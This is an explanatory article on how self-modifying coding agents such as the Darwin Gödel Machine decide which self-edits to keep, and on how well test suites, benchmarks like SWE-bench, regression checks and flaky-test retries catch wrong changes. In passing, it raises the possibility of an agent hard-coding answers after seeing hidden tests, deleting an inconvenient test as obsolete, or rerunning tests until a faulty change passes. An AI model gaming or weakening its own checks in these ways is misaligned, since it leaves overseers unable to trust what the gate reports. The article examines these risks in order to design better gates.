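# Automated testing as the check on self-modifying software

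## How a program that rewrites itself decides which changes to keep

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Training sets the model's parameters. Everything around the model (the prompts, the tools, the loop that feeds results back to it) is ordinary software, usually called the harness. Since the harness is code and the agent's job is editing code, the agent can edit its own harness. A self-modifying agent edits the code, prompts or tools it runs on and then works with the edited version.

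When an agent edits its own code, many of the edits make it worse, and some break it outright. Every such system therefore needs an acceptance gate, the rule and checks that decide whether a proposed change stays. In current systems, the gate is mostly automated testing. The edited agent must start up, pass some tests, and usually do well on a set of benchmark tasks.

### The loop and its notation

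One round of self-modification has five steps: propose a change, build the changed program, test it, measure it, then accept or discard it. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of the field, supply a convenient notation. At round $t$ the agent is

$$A_t = (S_t, H_t, \theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ stands for its memory, skills, tools and context, $H_t$ for the code that organises its work, and $\theta_t$ for the model's parameters. ($S_t$ and $H_t$ together are the harness in the sense above; the survey uses the word more narrowly, for a part of $H_t$.) Running the agent on a software task produces an artifact $z_t$, such as a patched program, along with a record of actions $\tau_t$ and feedback $f_t$, such as test results. An update mechanism $U$ turns this experience into a candidate, and the tilde marks it as only a proposal:

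$$\tilde{A}_{t+1} = U(A_t, \tau_t, f_t).$$

The acceptance rule is then

$$A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{A}_{t+1} & \text{if the candidate is accepted,} \\ A_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All the difficulty sits in the word "accepted".

The notation also distinguishes changes to $z_t$ from changes to $A_t$, which are easy to confuse. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, improves the programs it is working on, and Self-Refine has a model criticise and revise its own output. Zhou and colleagues count both as ordinary task solving, because the agent that starts the next task is the same as before.

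For testing, the difference is large. If an agent repairs a date-parsing library, the library's tests bear directly on the repair. If it rewrites its own file editor, the new editor can be free of bugs and still make the agent worse, for instance because the model uses it clumsily. What matters in that case is the expected gain

$$\Delta J_t = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D}\left[s(A_{t+1}, q; B) - s(A_t, q; B)\right],$$

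the average difference in score $s$ between the new agent and the old one, over tasks $q$ from the range $D$ on which the agent will work, with the same budget $B$ for both. No unit test measures this quantity. Someone has to run both agents on a sample of tasks and estimate it.

### The kinds of check

| Check | What happens | What it can reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compilation | A compiler translates source code into a form the machine can run | Malformed code and, in many languages, values of the wrong type |
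| Unit test | A short program calls one function on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones | A function that gives wrong answers on those inputs |
| Integration test | Several components run together, such as the harness with its editor and command shell | Parts that work alone and fail in combination |
| Regression suite | The tests accumulated from earlier work run again after each change | A change that breaks something that used to work |
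| Fuzzing | A tool feeds the program large numbers of generated inputs | Crashes and hangs on inputs that nobody thought to try |
| Performance benchmark | The program repeats a fixed workload while a timer or memory counter runs | A change that makes the program slower or more wasteful |
| Agent benchmark | The agent attempts a fixed set of tasks and a grader counts the successes | A change that lowers the agent's success rate |

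Each of these checks needs an oracle, which is a way to determine whether the observed behaviour is right. A compiler uses the definition of the language, a unit test uses an expected value that somebody wrote down, possibly wrongly, and fuzzing often uses only whether the program crashed. The strength of the checks also varies considerably between languages. The agents described below are written in Python, where compiling catches little beyond bad syntax, and a misspelt variable name goes undetected until the line containing it runs.

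A gate can keep a change that is wrong or brings no real improvement (a false acceptance), or discard one that is correct or a real improvement (a false rejection). Zhou and colleagues give an illustrative rule for admitting a new skill to an agent's library, which also applies to changes in general. The rule accepts a candidate if its estimated gain $\widehat{\Delta}$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$ and it passes a list of specified checks. Because $\widehat{\Delta}$ is estimated from a finite number of runs, a higher $\epsilon$ prevents some false acceptances but causes more false rejections.

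A false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection. Rejecting a good candidate wastes the money spent on it, but a later round may well propose the same idea again. A bad change that is accepted stays in the system, and the agent that contains it writes the next candidates. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish self-modifying agents from static models by the risk that a bad self-edit will persist in every later descendant.

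### Proof as the gate

The oldest rigorous proposal for deciding which changes to keep rules out false acceptances, at least in theory. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards after accounting for the resources used by computation. The searcher works through pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs until it finds a proof that running the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The program then runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

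Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is more useful than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code as it is includes continuing to search for a better rewrite, so the proof also shows that waiting would not be more useful. Schmidhuber therefore calls each accepted rewrite globally optimal. The guarantee holds only if the machine's axioms describe the environment correctly.

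A program that keeps only the changes it can prove beneficial will reject many good ones. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited resources must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. A real machine must also ignore those whose proofs do not fit into its time and memory. An agent built on a language model would have to ignore practically all improvements. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the model was trained and on the tasks it is given, and nobody has axioms for either. The system described in the paper still rewrites itself, but it tests changes on benchmark tasks instead of proving that they help.

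### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The main benchmark in that experiment was *SWE-bench*, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from about 90,000 pull requests (code changes that developers submit for review) in 12 open-source Python projects. They selected merged requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests with and without the developer's fix, and kept only cases where the fix made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. In each, the agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch without seeing the tests used to grade it.

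Those tests fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developer's fix is in, so they check that the issue is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch has not broken something else. A patch resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a half-finished repair and a repair that breaks another feature therefore count the same as no valid patch.

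The number of tests used to judge a fix varies by task. Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so in the other 60% a single test determines whether the issue counts as fixed. The median task has 51 further tests for existing behaviour, although *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) says these pass-to-pass tests are present only "where available".

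Both kinds of error occur in this grading. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the reported issue is that a function ignores one of its parameters. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that developers agreed on in a discussion the agent never sees, so almost any sensible fix fails. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes this case and how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks for such faults. The Darwin Gödel Machine used the resulting subset of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified.

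The screening missed many faulty tasks. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently and found material faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the solutions in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports false acceptances in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with the same grading idea. Some of that benchmark's tests cover so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes can pass, and this was human reviewers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the tasks.

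### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues' system starts from one simple agent written in Python, with a command shell and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. The underlying language model stays frozen, so only $S_t$ and $H_t$ change in the survey's notation. The system keeps a growing archive of agent versions, any of which can become the parent of a new one.

Each iteration begins by drawing parents at random from the archive. An agent that solves a fraction $\alpha_i$ of its benchmark tasks and already has $n_i$ working children gets the weight

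$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

and its chance of selection is proportional to that weight. An agent at 50% with no children has weight 0.5, and one at 20% has weight 0.047, roughly a tenth as much. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight has dropped to 0.045 and the two are about even. No agent's chance falls to zero, except that one with a perfect score drops out because it has nothing left to gain.

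A separate model reads the log of a task the parent failed and writes a feature request for one general improvement. The parent then implements the request in its own code, which produces the child. The system adds the child to the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, and discards it otherwise.

This filter has no minimum score. It accepts a child that does worse than its parent as long as the child still works, and the score matters only afterwards, through the selection weight. "Accepted" in the notation therefore covers both a pass/fail test of basic function and a preference for agents that perform well. Only 51.3% of the generated agents, or about 41 of 80, could edit code, so the pass/fail test alone rejected nearly half.

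There is a reason for letting weak agents in. The ancestry of the best agent includes two versions, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their own parents, and a gate that insisted on improvement at every step would have cut that line. Zhang and colleagues also ran variants of the system on SWE-bench:

| Variant | Best score |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 50.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent so far | 39.7% |
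| Original agent writes all the changes | 39.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% |

The gaps are wide, but the paper reports the variation across repeated runs only for Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Evaluating a child is the expensive part, so it is done in stages. Every child first attempts 10 SWE-bench tasks, mainly to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to 140 more, for a total of 200. The 40% threshold is a rule of thumb based on the noise in preliminary runs. The tasks have limited variety, since all 200 come from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and the first 10 all come from one, the web framework Django.

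Zhang and colleagues estimate that one pass over 60 tasks costs about $350. At that rate, testing the about 41 working agents would account for about $14,000 of the run's roughly $22,000 cost.

Over 80 iterations and about two weeks, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The strongest openly available agent built by people and checked by the SWE-bench team scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model. These results are from 2025, when the models used were no longer new. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), released in October 2024, wrote the changes and attempted the tasks, and OpenAI's o1 did the diagnosis.

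The changes were modest. One of those leading to the best agent added a function that rejects the agent's patch if it is empty or touches only test files, then has the agent try again, up to three attempts in all. Others let the editor show a range of lines or replace a single string.

The 50.0% score is open to some doubt because the diagnosing model saw the hidden tests of the failed task. Those tests were therefore not strictly held out, and the agent's code could have contained hard-coded answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found none. Better evidence comes from Polyglot, a benchmark that played no part in selecting the agent. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on it, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, so some of the improvement was evidently general.

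The design of the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption, which Zhang and colleagues state openly, that a higher score on coding benchmarks indicates better coding ability and hence a better ability to self-modify. They argue that rewriting an agent is itself a coding task. This is still an assumption, and a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, already chooses parents by the results of all their descendants instead of their own score alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine also cannot correct the assumption itself, because the archive and the selection rule lie outside the code that its agents may edit, whereas Schmidhuber's machine could in principle rewrite its own test for accepting changes.

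Later systems still use test results to decide which changes to keep, but they allocate their testing differently. Liu and colleagues show the agent several of its past attempts at once, or another agent's attempt at the same task, before it edits itself. With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the agent's score rose from 68.3% to 78.3% on a small sample of 60 SWE-bench tasks, a gain of six tasks. The run took about 96 hours on eight H100 processors.

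In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) rank proposed edits before running any of them, using a statistical prediction that takes little compute. They use separate tasks to guide the search and to compute the final score. On 100 short Python problems not used in the search, the final agent solved 87.0% with GPT-4o as its model, compared with 81.2% for the starting harness.

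## What a passing test suite shows about a change

A proof of the kind Schmidhuber's machine needs would hold for every case that its axioms describe. A test tries one case. Let a program $P$ turn an input $x$ into a behaviour $P(x)$, meaning its output together with any error messages, written files and so on. A specification $R$ determines which behaviours are acceptable for each input, and the program is correct if

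$$(x, P(x)) \in R \quad \text{for every possible input } x.$$

A test consists of a single input $x_i$ and an assertion $\phi_i$, which is a yes-or-no check on the program's behaviour $P(x_i)$. A suite passes if all its assertions hold. Each test is only a partial oracle, because it checks one input and only the features of the behaviour that the assertion examines. For example, a test that checks only a function's return value can pass even if the function also deletes a file.

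The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Passing tests don't show that the code works on untried inputs, and there are usually far too many inputs to try them all. A function that adds two 64-bit integers has $2^{128}$ possible pairs of inputs. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about $10^{22}$ years.

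A failing test reveals a fault in the program only if the test's assertion is right. Researchers call the difficulty of determining the right behaviour the oracle problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual sources of a verdict on a patch: an existing assertion, a newly written test, a reference implementation or a human reviewer. Any of these can be wrong, and running more tests does not correct a wrong expected value. Assertions can produce false acceptances if they are too weak or false rejections if they are too strict.

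Compilation and type checking are the weakest gates, although their results hold for every input. A type checker can establish that a function always returns a number, but not that the number is right. These checks still catch some faults that tests miss. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu describe an AI-written patch for the algebra library SymPy that passed its tests despite referring to an undefined error type, because no test ran that branch of the code. A static check for undefined names would have flagged the fault.

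### Coverage and mutation score

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run while the tests run. Mutation score is the share of deliberately planted faults that the tests detect. To measure it, a tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small fault, such as a "less than" changed to "less than or equal to". These copies are called mutants, and a suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it:

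$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants created} - \text{equivalent mutants}}.$$

An equivalent mutant behaves like the original on every input, so no test could kill it.

Suppose a shop's pricing function charges 10 per item for orders under 100 items and 9 per item for orders of 100 or more. One test orders 5 items and expects 50, and another orders 200 and expects 1,800. Together they cover 100% of the lines. A mutant that charges the higher price for an order of exactly 100 items still passes both tests. If somebody deleted the two expected values and left only the calls, coverage would still be 100%, but the suite would kill only mutants that crash or hang.

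Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, and mutation score measures how well they detect faults like the planted ones. A suite can have a low mutation score even when its author writes good code. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), coding agents wrote programs that passed most of the reference tests, but the best agent's own suites detected just over half of the mutants.

### How many accepted changes are wrong

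The share of accepted changes that are wrong depends on the gate and also on the candidates that reach it. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are correct, $s$ the share of correct candidates that the gate accepts, and $m$ the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Out of $N$ candidates, $pN$ are correct and $psN$ of those get through. Another $(1-p)N$ are wrong, and $(1-p)mN$ of those get through too. The chance that an accepted change is correct is therefore

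$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,m}.$$

Take $p = 0.6$, $s = 0.98$ and $m = 0.3$. The numerator is 0.588 and the denominator 0.588 + 0.12 = 0.708, so 83% of accepted changes are correct and about 17% are wrong. With the same gate and worse candidates, the result deteriorates quickly:

| Share of candidates correct ($p$) | Correct changes accepted, per 1,000 candidates | Wrong changes accepted, per 1,000 candidates | Wrong share of accepted changes |
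| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 588 | 120 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 294 | 210 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 98 | 270 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 20 | 294 | 94% |

Dividing the wrong changes by the correct ones gives a form that is easier to remember:

$$\frac{\text{wrong accepted}}{\text{correct accepted}} = \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{m}{s}.$$

Passing the test suite multiplies the odds that a change is wrong by $m/s$, the pass rate of wrong changes divided by that of correct ones. Here that ratio is about 0.31, whatever the odds were before testing. If $p$, the share of proposed changes that are correct, is below $m/(m+s)$, or 23% in this example, most accepted changes are wrong. When the only check is whether the code compiles, $m$ is close to 1, so the share of wrong changes barely falls.

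Automated program repair, which generated and tested patches long before language models, fell near the bottom of this table. Wang, Pradel and Liu cite a study in which Matias Martinez and colleagues inspected 84 patches that had passed the tests for a set of Java bugs and found only 11 correct. Wu and colleagues recount an analysis by Fan Long and Martin Rinard in which wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting the search consider more candidates could even reduce the number of correct repairs, because the system stopped at an early patch that passed, and that patch was more often wrong.

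### Wrong patches that pass

Language models propose far better patches than those older systems, but a sizeable share of the patches that pass are still wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu (ICSE 2026) studied 877 patches that three coding agents had written and that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers also ran each project's other tests, they found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) broke something.

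They then had a language model write tests to expose differences in behavior between each agent's patch and the developers' patch. They ran each test 20 times on both versions to remove flaky tests, whose results vary on the same code. The tests found differences for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A difference is not necessarily an error, though the percentage has since circulated as the share of incorrect patches. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51.

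One of the wrong patches concerns two-dimensional points in SymPy. With a certain option switched off, the library wrongly rejected points for having imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skips the check whenever the option is off, so the library now also accepts coordinates that really are imaginary. An undecidable case comes from the plotting library Matplotlib, where saving a figure to a file crashed. A reloaded figure loses its link to the drawing surface with the agent's fix but keeps it with the developers' fix, and nothing in the issue shows which behavior is right.

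Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate from the clear cases that 11% of passing patches are wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. The range is this wide because of the oracle problem, and inspecting more patches would not narrow it much.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built stronger test suites and used them to re-grade the leaderboard. A model first wrote tests for the lines that each developer's fix affects, and loosened any test that depended on incidental details of the fix. It then wrote plausible but wrong variants of the fix that passed the existing tests, and added tests to reject them. The new suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had previously passed, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, moving it from first place to fifth.

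One of the new tests concerns Django, which has to give a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only a password that was already text. Twenty-five patches passed it without converting the password to text, so they would fail on a numeric password. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, Yu and colleagues classed 46% as having fundamentally wrong logic and 29% as incomplete fixes.

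The experiment also measured the effects of coverage and mutation separately. Basic model-written tests exposed wrong patches in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had reached raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at mutants raised it to 251. Most of the remaining faults were in code that the tests already ran.

We can roughly estimate $m$ from these counts. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, for 15,000 attempts in total, and 8,857 of these (59%) passed both the original and the stronger tests. If the original tests accept 98% of correct patches, about 60% of the attempts were correct, and the 2,184 wrong patches that passed the original tests make up about 37% of all wrong attempts. The worked example above, with $p = 0.6$ and $m = 0.3$, is realistic for the best agents at the end of 2025, though it slightly understates the share of wrong patches that the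 gate lets through.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, looked for weaknesses in test suites by altering the developers' fixes rather than starting from the agents' patches. Their tool, STING, made the alterations using 32 fixed rules and a language model, and in 77% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks at least one altered version still passed. A gap in a suite does harm only if an agent's faulty patch passes because of it. When the researchers added 1,014 tests to close such gaps, the resolved rates of the top ten agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%.

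Patches from weaker models that pass the tests are wrong at a similar or higher rate. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,854 distinct passing patches by a 9-billion-parameter model and found 26.1% of them wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models called it incorrect and a script showed that it changed behaviour the developers' fix had left alone. This rule misses incomplete fixes, but it also wrongly counts some patches. When two of the researchers checked 15 of these verdicts, one agreed with 10 and the other with 12.

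The wrong share lay between 19% and 36% at every level of difficulty, so it varied much less than in the table above. The table holds $m$ constant, but $m$ must be low on tasks that a model rarely passes. This is partly a selection effect, because lax tests make a task look easy. A drop in $p$ can therefore raise the wrong share by less than the formula suggests, provided that wrong attempts at hard changes also fail in more obvious ways.

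Sometimes the fault is in the software that runs the tests or reads their results. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks approved by OpenAI's reviewers had let through 92 wrong patches. Another 79 had passed because the program that reads the test logs misread comments as test names and lost track of some results. Wu and colleagues mention an older repair experiment on the PHP language in which the patched interpreter was used in judging its own tests. The same problem arises when a self-modifying agent runs its tests with tools it has just edited.

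### What maintainers would merge

Passing every test is also a lower standard than software projects apply. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches as they would review any contribution. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the maintainers did not know who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR expresses all its results relative to that figure. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass the tests.

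This rate includes more than functional failures, because the maintainers gave poor code quality, such as verbose code or a disregard for the project's conventions, as the main reason for some rejections. They rejected the other patches mainly because they did not properly fix the problem or because they broke other code. Better tests might catch only these functional faults. Functional faults made up many of the rejections, as The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* points out, but the mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more passing patches that failed on core functionality than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. With Claude 4 Opus, the problems shifted towards quality alone.

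METR cautions that the models had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to review, and that newer models may do better. Code quality still matters for an agent that edits itself, because each round builds on the code from earlier rounds.

### Correct work that fails

Correct changes can also fail tests. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 selected tasks. In 35.5% of them, the tests require a particular implementation. For example, one issue is a request for the code checker Pylint to show type hints in its diagrams, but the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that nobody requested. One SymPy issue reports a single missing solution to an equation, but the tests also cover two other bugs that the developers fixed in the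 same pull request.

Estimates of how common such tests are differ widely. Epoch AI, a research group, put the share of flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified at 5% to 10%. METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's figure implies that at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. Much of the gap comes from how the tasks were selected, since OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, and those are more likely to have faulty tests.

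Zhang and colleagues measured that concentration in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built in the same way as SWE-bench. Two language models flagged suspicious assertions and wrote alternative fixes that follow the issue. An assertion counted as faulty only if it rejected one of these fixes. In their sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that the 9-billion-parameter model never solved had a faulty assertion, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. For one task, adding one sentence to the issue raised the model's success from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

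People tend to blame the program first when a test fails. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own test suite, 24 of which rejected correct work. The researchers had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

OpenAI moved to SWE-Bench Pro partly to escape these problems, then audited that benchmark too. Its automated pipeline classified 27.4% of the 731 tasks as broken, and human reviewers put the figure at 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark. By then the best score had reached 80.3%, so models must have been passing some of the broken tasks. Lax tests account for part of that. A model can also pass an overly strict test by using prior knowledge. On a SWE-bench Verified task whose tests require an unmentioned parameter called `edit_only`, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. Such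 a test rewards knowledge of the original fix rather than the ability to repair the fault.

In the acceptance formula, false rejections lower $s$. This raises the share of accepted changes that are wrong, because fewer correct changes are accepted.

### How far stronger suites help

Better tests find more wrong patches, but each round of strengthening has still missed an unknown number. Yu and colleagues ran UTBoost's added tests on the 11,041 patches in the *SWE-ABS* study. Those tests rejected 105 patches, while the study's own tests rejected 2,184. Anyone relying on UTBoost's tests alone would have concluded that about 1% of passing patches were wrong. In SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues turned confirmed counterexamples into 493 new tests, which caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches.

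Strengthening a test suite can also make it reject correct patches. The tests that SWE-ABS generated were too closely tied to the developers' fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and the researchers had to correct them by hand. Leaving those tasks out reduces the rejected share from 19.78% to about 15%. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), the agent-written tests that rejected the most incorrect patches, 88.57%, accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones, meaning those that passed the benchmark's official tests. With $p = 0.6$, those rates lower the share of accepted changes that are wrong from 17% to 13%, but they also lower the number of correct changes accepted per 1,000 candidates from 588 to 301.

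Careful test design may reduce wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together, rather than trading one for the other. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a comparison by the company Datacurve, in which a language model judged patches for 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and the newer DeepSWE. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones, while DeepSWE's accepted 0.3% and rejected 1.1%. At DeepSWE's rates, under 3% of accepted changes would be wrong even with $p = 0.1$. The sample is small and the judge was itself a model, but the difference between the benchmarks is large.

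Adding a second test suite helps only to the extent that it catches faults the first one misses. Two suites that each let through 30% of wrong changes would together let through 9% if their misses were independent. If both suites are based on the same misreading of the task, which can happen when one model writes both the patch and the tests, the combined figure stays near 30%.

SWE-ABS, STING and UTBoost also need a fix already known to be correct to check their new tests against, and a self-modifying agent usually does not have one. When an agent rewrites its own file editor, it can use the old editor as the reference for behaviour that should stay the same, but it has no reference yet for the behaviour that is supposed to change.

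## Regressions: changes that break what used to work

A regression is the loss, through a change, of something that worked before. To state this exactly, let $P$ be the old program, $P'$ the new one, and $R'$ the specification that applies once the change is in. The change causes a regression if there is an input $x$ for which

$$(x, P(x)) \in R' \quad \text{and} \quad (x, P'(x)) \notin R'.$$

A change is a regression if the new program mishandles some input that the old program handled correctly, judged by the current specification. The definition uses the current specification because some changes are meant to alter what counts as correct.

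A test can fail because of a regression, an incomplete feature, or an intended change. Suppose an agent has to add a student discount to the shop's pricing function from the coverage example, where the price per item falls from 10 to 9 at 100 items. If students still pay full price afterwards, the feature is incomplete. If an order of 200 items now costs 2,000 instead of 1,800, the agent has caused a regression. If the shop decides to start the bulk price at 50 items, an old test that expects 60 items to cost 600 will fail because of an intended change.

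| Outcome | Old program, by the current specification | New program, by the current specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression | Right | Wrong |
| Incomplete new feature | Wrong | Wrong |
| Intended change | Wrong | Right |

Automated checks use a simpler rule. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts a regression whenever a change makes a previously passing test fail. In an ordinary project, this rule misses any lost functionality that no test covers, and it counts intended changes as regressions until somebody updates the tests.

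### When the old test is out of date

Updating the tests can be harder than it sounds. Suppose an agent's file editor returns whole files, and a test checks that opening a 5,000-line file returns 5,000 lines. The agent changes the editor to return 200 lines at a time so that the model reads much less irrelevant text. The test now fails, as it should under the new specification.

But suppose another tool in the harness uses the editor to compare a file before and after an edit. That tool now receives only the first 200 lines and misses every change further down. The old test is out of date as a description of the editor, but it is the only test that catches this regression, so deleting it as obsolete would hide the problem. In a self-modifying agent, the same model may write the change and decide that the test is obsolete, so it makes sense for the gate to treat an edit to an old test as a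 separate change that needs its own justification.

Benchmarks avoid this problem by using later code, which a live system doesn't yet have. SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests are ones that still passed after the developers' own fix, and SWE-CI takes its tests from a later version of each project.

### How small risks compound

Let $r$ be the probability that an accepted change carries a regression that the gate did not detect. If this probability is the same for every change and the changes are independent, then

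$$P(n \text{ changes all clean}) = (1-r)^n.$$

With $r = 1\%$ and $n = 100$, this is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

| $r$ | 10 changes all clean | 100 changes all clean | 1,000 changes all clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 7.8% | 44% | 0.03% | practically 0% |

The last row uses the share of passing patches that failed the projects' other tests in Wang, Pradel and Liu's study. Running the full suite catches those regressions but misses the ones that no test covers. For a 90% chance that 1,000 changes cause no regressions, $r$ has to be about one in 10,000.

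Independence is a strong assumption, and the formula actually needs a little less. Let $r_i$ be the chance that change $i$ causes a regression, given that all the earlier changes were clean. Then it is always true that

$$P(n \text{ changes all clean}) = (1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_n),$$

and the simple formula holds if every $r_i$ equals $r$. There are several reasons why they might not be equal.

The simple formula can be too pessimistic because some programs are more fragile than others. If half of all programs never suffer regressions and the other half suffer them at 2% per change, the average is still 1%, but about 57% of programs survive 100 changes, compared with 37% if every program had the average rate. The survivors are then mostly robust programs, and the regressions are concentrated in the fragile ones. The formula can also be too optimistic. If each change makes the code harder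 to understand, the risk of regression per change, $r_i$, rises over time.

The formula also leaves out repair. A program that had a regression at some point may be fine today. If each change adds $r$ regressions on average, and each existing regression has a chance $h$ of being fixed per round, the number of regressions settles at around $r/h$. With $r = 1\%$ and $h = 5\%$, that is 0.2 regressions, which most projects could tolerate. If no test reveals the faults and $h$ is only 0.1%, the number climbs towards ten over thousands of rounds.

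### Flaky tests

A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same code, typically because of timing, network access, random numbers or leftovers from the previous test. False alarms are common in large suites even when each test is quite reliable. If 6,000 tests each fail spuriously once in 10,000 runs, about 45% of full runs contain at least one false alarm.

The best-known measurements date from 2016, when John Micco of Google reported that about 1.5% of the company's test runs gave a flaky result, that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree, and that 84% of observed switches from pass to fail involved a flaky test. Developers who see a failure therefore have good reason to suspect the test first, and they usually rerun it until it passes.

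Retrying does no harm if the regression makes the test fail every time. The danger lies in regressions that are themselves intermittent, such as two processes that now occasionally write to the same file at once. If such a fault makes a test fail with probability $f$ on each run, and the gate accepts the change as soon as one of $k$ runs passes, then

$$P(\text{accepted}) = 1 - f^k.$$

If a change has probability $f = 0.6$ of failing each test run, it passes a single run 40% of the time. With three attempts, it passes at least once 78% of the time. An agent that can rerun tests without limit will eventually get almost any intermittent fault through.

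A fairer procedure reruns the failing test on both the old and the new code and compares how often it fails on each. This takes many runs. If a test used to fail once in 100 runs and now fails once in 20, the new code still passes ten runs in a row about 60% of the time.

Screening out flaky tests beforehand has the same difficulty. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, ran tests three times, and Wang, Pradel and Liu ran theirs 20 times. A test that fails one run in 20 on average passes three runs in a row 86% of the time and 20 in a row 36% of the time. Three runs therefore remove the flakiest tests but leave many that fail only occasionally.

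### Regressions over many rounds

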